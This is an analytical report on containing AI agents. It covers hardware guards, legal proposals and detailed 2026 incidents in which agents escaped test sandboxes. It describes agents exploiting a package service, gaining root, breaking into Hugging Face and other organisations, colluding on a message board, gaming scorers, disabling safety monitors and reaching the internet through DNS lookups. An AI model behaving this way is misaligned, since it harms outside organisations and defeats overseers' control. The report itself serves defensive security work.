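NVIDIA announced Sentry on September 28. It runs on the company's BlueField-4 chips, which handle network traffic separately from the main processor. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reported that the chip sits on the path between an agent and its model in one of NVIDIA's server designs. Sentry can quarantine an agent that tries to cross its software boundary, within milliseconds according to NVIDIA. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes Sentry as an optional layer of a platform that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with.

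Sentry is the closest of these designs to Guillotine's separate guard, but it enforces preset limits on an agent's requests. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* called it a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

Airlock has a working prototype, but the prototype runs on a development board that only approximates the Arm processors Airlock is designed for. Abdollahi and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks and ran each six times. With Airlock, the average time rose only about 7%, from 85.7 seconds to 91.4, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for answers from its model. When each new encrypted web connection also had to wait for an outside service to log it, the average was 95.0 seconds. The agent called its model over the internet, so the prototype contained the agent's tools and files but not the model. Airlock does not guarantee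 protection against misuse of a permitted service.

*Containment Verification* (2026) uses a machine-checked proof that the software between an AI and the outside world will never emit an action that its policy forbids, whatever the AI requests. The approach needs no new hardware and resembles Guillotine's plan for a verified hypervisor, but on a smaller scale. The proof covers only actions that pass through the modelled interface, so it would not cover a side channel in the processor.

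Another approach attaches the guard to the GPUs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes putting a "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure with each AI chip, so that developers can prove claims about how they use their computing power. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), recommends designs that can be fitted to existing chips and servers where possible. The main purpose is to let rival companies or countries check one another, but a guard with each chip would also avoid Guillotine's reliance on the main processor to supervise every GPU.

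### A legal duty and a safe harbour

A company that thought its model was safe would have little reason to pay for Guillotine's protections. Mickens and colleagues therefore add a fourth layer to the hardware, software and kill switches. This layer, the "policy hypervisor", is a set of laws that would specify how to build Guillotine systems and require potentially dangerous models to run on them.

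The proposed rules would apply to models that pose a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, which already puts extra duties on such models. The Act lets the European Commission ask for technical documents and source code. Inspectors could use the code to check that a model was written for Guillotine's ports. Regulators could also request an attestation from a running system over the network. They would audit the hardware and the machinery for cutting cables or flooding the building in person, much as inspectors check compliance with nuclear weapons treaties.

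In return, companies would get a safe harbour, a clause that reduces their legal liability if they followed best practice and their model caused harm anyway. Mickens and colleagues propose this incentive because they accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run.

A legal duty could not take effect until someone had built and tested the processors. Writing one design into law might also exclude a better one, so lawmakers could instead require results, such as a guard that the model cannot change, and let companies choose how to achieve them. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) identifies this kind of gap in the AI Act, which requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments for testing AI systems before release, but does not specify the technology. The KNOX prototype runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips that companies can already buy. It checks each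 of an agent's actions against an approved list and gives regulators signed evidence without showing them the weights. However, it is designed to stop outsiders from misleading an agent that uses trusted models, which is easier than containing a hostile model.

A safe harbour that reduced liability whenever a company used approved hardware could also give the company less reason to spend money on dangers the hardware does not address, such as a model that talks its users into something harmful. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the protection to harm caused by an escape.

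## How isolation failed in the incidents of 2026

Guillotine is only a design. In 2026 companies tested their most capable models behind ordinary containers, package services and network rules, and several times the models acted on other people's systems. At OpenAI the models broke through barriers, while in other tests they had been given internet access, either by mistake or on purpose. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case, because OpenAI published a timeline and outside researchers read many of the agents' transcripts.

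### The barriers around OpenAI's agents

Each run at OpenAI had its own container and got its libraries from an internal package service, a self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory.

| Barrier | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A container for each run | Keep an agent's code away from the machine beneath it and from other agents | Two agents gained root on the virtual machine beneath |
| Package service | Supply libraries without an internet connection | Agents exchanged messages there and reached the internet through its flaws |
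| Shared credential for that service | Let agents install packages | It also let them write files that other agents could read |
| Outbound network controls | Block direct connections to the internet | They blocked a direct attempt, but not requests that went through the package service |
| Alerts | Warn staff of suspicious activity | Staff investigated twice, and the tests went on |

### From a missing file to an administrator's account

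The incidents began with tasks that agents could not complete. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the files through the package service, but its attempt left a file on the service. On May 12, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own. The shared credential let them write to the service, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

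By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, partly with information from these notes. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting forbidden internet access.

In late June the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On June 26 they went further, using another flaw to become administrators of the package service and creating accounts there that would remain after their runs ended.

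The next day, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept their access until July 4, when their heavy use crashed the service. Responders then found the unauthorised accounts and took the service offline. Over the next two days, they removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed function and built a new copy of the service, which erased the messages. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the importance of the message board, although staff elsewhere in the company had seen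 it in May.

The repair fixed the flaw that responders had found, but the agents could still reach the internet through the package service until OpenAI removed the service from the environment later that month.

### Two weeks in July

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents regained internet access through the rebuilt service, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agents could post with only the permissions they needed to install packages. As the researchers understood it, nobody had designed the package service to hide one user's activity from another. OpenAI had therefore separated the agents' containers but connected them all to a service that did not isolate its users from one another.

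On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day agents used accounts like these to upload specially made datasets. The Hugging Face servers that automatically processed users' datasets also held credentials for the company's production systems. Agents obtained those credentials and then ran commands on the servers. In less than 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of these server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

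Hugging Face's private network was one of the barriers that failed. The company's code repositories accepted connections only from inside that network, but the agents had stolen a key that let them add an outside machine to it.

The agents launched part of the attack from a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. They took full control of the customer's container, but Modal said that its own platform and isolation were not compromised.

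Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

Agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's systems, and on July 19 they took over much of the research environment. The times in OpenAI's list show how quickly this happened:

- 12:03 UTC: a monitoring tool reports unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service.
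- 14:43: agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.
- 15:59: agents get out of one of the package service's containers and gain root on the machine that hosts it.
- 17:37: responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs.

The worst of that day's damage therefore came after the alert. Agents running a different internal model also regained administrator access to the package service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they used signing keys left behind by earlier agents. OpenAI gave each run its own container, but the package service kept what earlier runs left there, which broke Lampson's rule against memory between calls.

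On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two investigations. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from the environment. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

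### The containers failed too

On July 9, one agent escaped its sandbox container and gained root on the virtual machine that the sandbox ran on, and a second agent did the same later that night, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Early press accounts, such as the one in The Stack, had placed the failure outside the sandboxes, which was a fair reading of what OpenAI had published by then.

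After the container failed, the second agent tried to connect to the internet. The outbound network controls blocked the connection as designed, but the agent got around them through the package service. OpenAI did not report that either agent took over the physical machine hosting the virtual one.

The Stack was still right about the main route. Agents reached the internet on July 8, before anyone had gained root on the virtual machine, so they did not need to break out of the container to attack Hugging Face. Stronger sandboxes alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

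The report also shows that, in its research environment, OpenAI had not fully followed Bhardwaj's advice to use microVMs. OpenAI did not require them for every run there until July 20. Even that rule would not have covered the July 19 breach, in which agents escaped from a container belonging to a supporting service. They exploited an already public flaw in the Linux kernel, so faster updates might have stopped them.

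According to OpenAI's list of events, monitoring tools raised alarms on June 27, July 5 and July 19. After the first alarm, staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but made the mistake of letting them continue. Jason Keirstead, the security executive who criticised OpenAI's use of a package proxy, also told The Stack that the environment seemed to have no monitoring, which the list of events contradicts.

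### Tasks with no solution

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible to complete as intended.

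Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

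Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to find answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text that each task asked for, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. If the researchers are right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

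The message board made the agents more capable as a group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the rest information. Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning, and left without joining in.

Training had probably made this behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not do this. It gained root access on its machine, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Some of the training also took place while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. A model rewarded for using gaps in isolation could therefore learn to look for more of them.

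METR's independent investigation supports only part of OpenAI's account. It mainly covered July 7 to 13, left out the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and did not check the company's report. The researchers used AI agents to read much of the material, and these agents were often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The facts about root access and early alerts come from OpenAI, which had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings.

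### Anthropic's review and Irregular's test network

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic found three such cases. In each, the model then broke into the systems of an organisation unconnected to the test.

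Claude had no barrier to break, although ITPro describes it as escaping. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests. When Claude came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes all four:

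- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and real systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the case disclosed in September, entered another organisation's system. It tried to abort but failed, and then read a user's personal information.

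Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate is weak evidence about the strength of any barrier, because most of those runs may have had no open connection to misuse. A better measure would be how often the model attacked a real system in runs that had an open connection.

The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse. A model that believes everything around it is simulated has less reason to stop when it finds a customer database. Evaluators should therefore test whether a network is closed before telling the model so.

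Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro that these cases showed "a clear design fault" by people, since models reach the internet only if humans give them access or tools. That describes Anthropic's cases well but fits the OpenAI case less well. OpenAI gave its agents a package service, and they used previously unknown flaws in it to get access that nobody had meant to give them.

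Irregular had the same problem in a test of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. One model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's data. Test designers can avoid such matches by using names that nobody can register, but a sealed network would have prevented the harm even with a matching name.

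Irregular also reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same testing environment. Several developers had relied on one outside evaluator to keep its test network closed, and the isolation failed for all of them.

### Tests with internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's case, which also became public in August, differs because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had to break into three simulated networks. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not cover what they could do on the open internet.

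The institute counted 19 actions that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Hindustan Times. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent invented identities to try to plant malware. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the attack did not work.

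The institute meant to limit attacks to the simulated networks but enforced that limit only through instructions, so no isolation barrier failed. An allowlist of download sites would have prevented many of these actions, but it would have made the test less realistic. The test began on July 25. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff then contained the activity within about an hour.

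A test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October raised a similar problem. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, asked 80 agents for the answers to ten problems that did not exist, supposedly from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents were free to consult Epoch's website. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, they searched for administrator credentials, tried to break into the site and impersonated Epoch's employees.

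Epoch noticed the attempts and agreed that the test could continue on a local copy of the site. The agents detected that it was a copy and found the real site. Trajectory Labs blocked the real site's address, and the agents found another address for it. When the testers blocked all direct connections to Epoch, one agent read the site's public pages through a third-party web service. The agents also set up a message board to share their findings.

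Each repair in that test closed one route and left the rest of the internet open. Under default-deny rules, the testers would have had to identify only the few necessary destinations rather than every path the agents might find. The test closely resembled ExploitGym. The models came from different companies, but in both cases they faced an impossible task and tried to break into outside systems and communicate through a message board.

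OpenAI's agents on public wikis also had more access than they needed. Based on outside researchers' findings, Willison thought a proxy let the agents read the web widely but write only to a short list of approved domains. The list included a large cloud storage service, and Willison questioned why the agents were allowed to write to it at all. Agents also found a way to make the proxy accept other destinations. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI kept quiet about one of the wiki cases for weeks.

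### OpenAI's second training pause

On August 18 OpenAI announced tighter security for its sandboxes, but on September 20 an agent in training got out again. The agent had no internet access for its information-search task, but it could still look up domain names, and it used these lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since the August changes.

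In February, OpenAI finished closing a similar path that Check Point had found in ChatGPT's code sandbox. Seven months later, a path of this kind was open in a training environment, which OpenAI called a gap in its network restrictions.

When an OpenAI agent got online during training, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the system that should have automatically shut down the run failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run continued for another two and a half hours, a figure also given in Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months.

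By then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before July 20, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some of these incidents, agents leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. Kahn also reported that Transluce, an independent research group, had found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

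OpenAI's disclosures continued in November. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal model whose approved proxy had stopped working. The model wrote its own network code and probed cloud services, trying to reach the internet. Kovacs does not report that it succeeded. OpenAI had already found that its models probed their surroundings more when their usual tools failed, so a broken proxy may be a risk even though it blocks traffic.

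Other disclosures involved oversight more than isolation. In October two coding agents switched off or removed safety monitors, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

### Four causes

The incidents had four main causes, and a single incident can have more than one. A flaw is a software fault that an agent exploits. A misconfiguration leaves open a path that the operator meant to close. Excessive permission means the operator deliberately allowed more than the task needed. A slow response does not start an incident, but it gives an agent more time to do damage.

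| Incident | Flaw | Misconfiguration | Excessive permission | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July | Package service, kernel, Hugging Face's servers | None identified as decisive | Shared credential; agents could write to a common service | About eight weeks from the first sighting to shutdown |
| OpenAI's agents on wikis | Proxy's check of destinations | Unclear | Broad list of sites open to writing | Weeks before disclosure |
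| Anthropic's first three cases | None needed to get online | Internet left open | None known | Found only by a later review |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI's models | None needed to get online | Internet left open | None known | Tests paused after discovery |
| UK AI Security Institute | None needed to get online | None known | Open internet with few rules for its use | Three days to notice, about an hour to contain |
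| Test of Gemini 4 Argon | None needed to get online | None known | Access to a live website | Testers blocked routes one by one |
| OpenAI, September 20 | None reported | Gap in network restrictions | Access to name lookups | 15 minutes to notice, two and a half hours more to stop |

Of these cases, only the attack on Hugging Face clearly depended on previously unknown flaws to get agents online. That attack was the most serious, but faster patching would not have prevented most of the others. A simple network test before each run would have caught the open connections in Anthropic's and Irregular's cases. It would not have helped the UK institute, which already knew its agents were online.

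The response times also show that good monitoring is not enough. The institute took days to notice but about an hour to act. In September OpenAI noticed within minutes but took hours to act. In June its staff understood much of what was happening and chose not to stop it. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But the company improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is less convincing as evidence that they would catch the next one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it.

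The list is probably incomplete. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, and outside researchers, not OpenAI, made the wiki messages public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. That count covers many kinds of misbehaviour besides failures of isolation, and it includes the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when more people were looking for such incidents, so it is unclear how much of the increase was real.

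## When several layers are safer than one

Defence in depth means using several controls so that one failure does not defeat them all. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI recommended several independent controls for each security goal, to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. But the number of controls is a poor guide to safety, because OpenAI's research environment already had containers, network rules and alerts when the agents got out.

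The argument for adding layers has three premises:

1. Each layer stops some failures that the others would let through.
2. The layers fail independently, so a fault in one does not make a fault in another more likely.
3. Staff notice a breach of one layer, and act on it, before the next one falls.

### Layers on the same path

Suppose an operator has three barriers that fail independently, each with a 1% chance of failing. If an agent must get through all three to reach the internet, its chance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If each barrier closes a different exit, the agent needs only one of them to fail, and its chance is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. An inventory that only lists the three controls would not show which case applies.

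At OpenAI, the package service gave agents a path around both the container and the network rules.

Some attacks on coding tools avoid the sandbox in a similar way. In *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, Olson describes cases involving Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Antigravity, in which an agent got trusted software outside its sandbox to run code the agent had written. A second sandbox around the agent would not have helped, because the code would have run outside both. *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, an SC Media commentary by researchers who presented seven such cases at the Black Hat security conference, concludes that the boundary must cover every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output.

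A new layer can also add a path, as the bug in Docker Sandboxes' key-holding proxy did.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several controls at once. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with a simple model. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, and a share β of those failures has a cause that defeats every layer, the chance that all of them fail is

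$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n.$$

If three layers each fail 1% of the time and share no causes of failure, *P* is one in a million. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, and the second adds less than one in a million. This modest amount of sharing makes a complete failure about a thousand times as likely.

Common-cause failures also change what the operator should spend money on. If β, the share of failures that are common-cause, is a tenth, adding a third layer reduces the total risk by only about 7%, while halving β cuts it in half. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured value of β for AI sandboxes. In addition, some shared faults would defeat only two of the three layers.

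Five shared causes are especially common:

- **One credential.** Many OpenAI research runs used the same login for the package service. It let agents write messages to one another, and they later exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator rights.
- **One kernel version.** Separate hosts can fail together, as containers on one host can, if they all run the same unpatched version.
- **One identity service.** The fault in Microsoft's Entra ID could have let an intruder log in as an administrator on dedicated and shared servers alike.
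- **One control plane.** On July 19, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which can pass internet traffic to internal machines. They had also read credentials for the monitoring tool, so the same intrusion threatened both the network boundary and the alarm.
- **One team's assumption.** A mistaken belief, such as the one that Claude's test network was closed, can affect the instructions, the network settings and the decision not to check either.

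### From one run to many

A very small risk per run can still be too large for a company that runs models many thousands of times. If each run has probability *q* of a breach and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *N* runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The table uses 141,000 runs, roughly the number Anthropic reviewed after OpenAI's disclosure. The probabilities are illustrative.

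| Chance of a breach per run | Average number of breaches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 141 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 76% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1 in 14 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Runs are rarely independent, however. Suppose the 141,000 runs use 100 shared environments, and each environment has a one-in-100,000 chance of a hole that lets out every run inside it. The average number of escaped runs is still 1.4, but the chance of any escape falls to about 0.1%. If an escape happens, 1,410 runs get out together. An operator with a clean record might therefore have strong barriers, or might just not have had a hole in any environment so far.

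Anthropic's review found a small cluster of this kind. According to the consultancy ControlPlane, the company's first three incidents involved six separate runs.

A percentage can also give the wrong idea of how barriers fail. A software barrier usually either has a particular flaw or doesn't, so an agent that knows how to exploit the flaw may get through almost every time. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and techniques on their message board, so one agent's success made later agents more likely to succeed.

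### Noticing the first breach

OpenAI argues that an agent facing several independent controls must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite". This is true only if somebody repairs each control soon after it fails. Otherwise an agent can defeat the controls one at a time and keep what it has gained.

Finding and repairing breaks quickly can reduce risk more than adding another layer. Suppose two independent layers each break once in 1,000 days of normal operation. If staff find and repair every break within a day, both layers are broken on about one day in a million. If each break goes unnoticed for 100 days, each layer is broken about 9% of the time, and both are broken on about one day in 120. These figures are illustrative, and they understate the risk during an attack, because an agent that has broken one layer will probably start on the next.

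The events of July 9 show how an operator can miss the warning that a working layer provides. The network controls blocked an agent that had gained root access outside its container. The block was a sign that the sandbox had failed, but OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between then and July 19.

Detection can work better than this. In October 2026 the French AI company Mistral said that its Large 4 model had tried to operate outside its testing environment and that the company had cut it off. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that summarises interviews by the magazine CSO Online, reports that Dan Wallach of RAND cited this as a good example.

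### OpenAI's redesign of August 2026

OpenAI's technical report describes a new architecture for its research systems. The design assumes that an attack may compromise any one workload, service or machine, possibly through a flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI wants agents to have few or no ways out even if they take over a whole cluster.

The table lists the main changes. The last column gives possible shared causes that an assessor would need to rule out, not faults that anyone has found.

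| Change | Weakness it addresses | Possible shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code | Agents escaped from containers | One flaw in the virtual machine software on every host |
| Separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster | Agents reached the internet indirectly | An exception that both sets of rules allow |
| Workloads cannot alter their own network boundaries | Agents created new network entry points | An administrator account that controls both boundaries |
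| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | The package service became a way out | Another service that all sandboxes still use |
| Regular tests with OpenAI's own models | Several small changes can open a gap | A blind spot common to the testing model and the tested one |

The first two changes use different mechanisms, which suggests that they are independent. A flaw in a virtual machine monitor would not normally change a cluster's firewall. OpenAI calls the two network layers independent but does not say whether different administrators manage them or whether the same software installs both sets of rules.

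The rule that workloads can't change their own boundaries may matter most, because if an agent can edit a firewall, two layers protect no better than one. OpenAI had already added controls in July to prevent anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers in that environment.

For detection, OpenAI is adding sensors on host machines, tripwires that a legitimate workload should never touch, and automated checks that the controls still work. Monitors also read the models' written reasoning. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the run unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI was still developing a way to stop runs automatically if nobody responded to an alert.

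All this slows research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many workloads involving cyber research or OpenAI's next model, Astra, would stay paused until they met the tougher standard. SC Media's commentary adds that the company moved staff to security and safety work and delayed frontier research.

The September 20 escape through domain name lookups was an early test of the new controls, though OpenAI has not said whether that run had all of them. If it did, the lookups may have been an exception that both network layers allowed. Monitoring worked much faster than in July, but the automatic shutdown failed.

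### What outsiders can verify

The outside reviews that OpenAI (2026) announced in July dealt mainly with the incident, although CrowdStrike also helped suggest improvements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the repairs. The technical report contains no test results for the finished system.

James Mickens, one of Guillotine's designers, said in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the companies' explanations were plausible but that the public could not fully verify them. He praised the companies for publishing anything and understood why a company might not want to describe its sandbox in detail, although more outside reviewers would find more faults. The technical report, which came out after he spoke, gave a detailed timeline, but outsiders still cannot inspect the firewall rules or repeat the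 tests.

Outsiders can observe containment failures more easily than successes, as the agents' messages on public wikis showed. They cannot count the attempts that a barrier stopped, so a month without reported escapes could mean that containment worked, that no agent tried to escape, or that nobody has found the escape yet.

### Attempts to score sandboxes

A common scale would at least let a company state what its sandbox does. RAND's five levels rate protection against theft of model weights, while the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, rates the sandbox itself. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar column by the chief executive of Coder, explains how the taxonomy works and tries to apply it to the OpenAI incident. Coder sells development environments, so it may benefit if customers start to compare sandboxes.

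The taxonomy has seven layers: separation from the host, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

- 0 means no enforcement.
- 1 means that the program inside can ignore the rule.
- 2 means that software enforces the rule and the program cannot switch it off, but an operator can change it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces the rule and nobody can undo it once it applies.
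- 4 means that the protected thing is absent from the sandbox, as when a sandbox has no network device.

A second score, from 0 to 3, rates how finely an operator can set each control. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2.

The column used OpenAI's early public statements to give the network boundary a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1. It could not score several other layers because OpenAI had described the environment only as highly isolated. The later technical report fills some of these gaps by identifying the sandboxes as containers. Containers would probably earn a 3 for separation from the host, yet two agents still gained root on the virtual machine beneath them.

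According to the column, the taxonomy also does not cover responses to a breach, such as a kill switch or automatic replacement of stolen credentials. It rates whether logs exist and resist tampering, but not how soon a person learns of an attack. A sandbox could therefore score well for logging and still fail to meet the third premise of defence in depth.

Another weakness of the method for combining products is that the result shows which kinds of control are present, but not whether one fault would defeat them all. An operator takes the highest score at each layer, so two good network barriers from different makers score no better than one. Two products that depend on the same kernel also score the same as two that do not.

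The project has scored 26 products, mostly from their documentation. It also provides a program that checks a real sandbox against its claimed scores, which could catch a missing or misconfigured rule. Finding an unknown flaw requires an attack, like those in the container-escape benchmark or Vercel's paid challenge to outside hackers.

### The dispute over better sandboxing

Some security specialists think the incidents mainly show poor engineering. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO Online that the agents exploited a hole left by bad configuration (Hermes). Dominic White of Orange Cyberdefense blamed embarrassingly basic flaws (van Rooyen, 2026, *'Really embarrassing': SA expert on OpenAI's agent escape*). Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) likewise pointed to preventable weaknesses in human-built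 test environments.

This explains the open connections in Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's decision to let a run continue after an alert. It explains the Hugging Face attack less fully, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws, which even quick patching could not have fixed. OpenAI could still have prevented a single flawed service from giving the agents access to the internet, so the critics are right about the design even if they understate what the agents did.

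*AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that other researchers do not think better security alone will prevent similar incidents. Olson argues that a sandbox is software with bugs, and that models keep getting better at finding them. The virtual machine escapes reported by Trail of Bits support her second point.

Both accounts serve commercial interests. Many critics of the AI companies' engineering sell security products, and Olson mentions the cynical view that dramatic stories about powerful models help the companies that build them. Even some security vendors combine barriers with changes to the agent's behaviour. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Evan Peña of the security start-up Armadin describes an agent that tried to break out of a virtual machine during a basic exercise. His company responded by adding guardrails, rules of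 engagement and more context.

The right fix depends on why the agent crossed the boundary. In *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, Huang (2026) classes one of the July disclosures as an operations failure and the other as an alignment failure, in which the model pursued something its developers did not want. He finds little overlap between the fixes for each. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* draws a similar contrast between Anthropic's model, which misunderstood where it was, and OpenAI's, which appears to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle.

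Training a model to stay within bounds can therefore act as another layer, and OpenAI plans to do more of it. But this layer may fail at the same time as the sandbox. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and more time to reason, conditions that also give an agent longer to search for a flaw in the sandbox. Behavioural controls can also fail together, because a system prompt, a direct order and a promise from the model all depend on the model's cooperation. The Hindustan Times editorial *AI security needs to get much more robust* describes an OpenAI agent that agreed to stop visiting unauthorised databases and then resumed.

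Green (2026), a cryptographer who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, considers this dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* He criticises OpenAI for responding slowly, and in particular for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. He also notes that agents were still escaping in September.

Green, in a passage that Willison quotes, describes a danger that would remain even if each sandbox were well engineered. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in the package service changed what their readers did. Green argues that if such notes spread through email or shared documents instead, personal agents would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one victim to the next. He says OpenAI has evidence that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, though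 nobody has seen such a worm outside tests.

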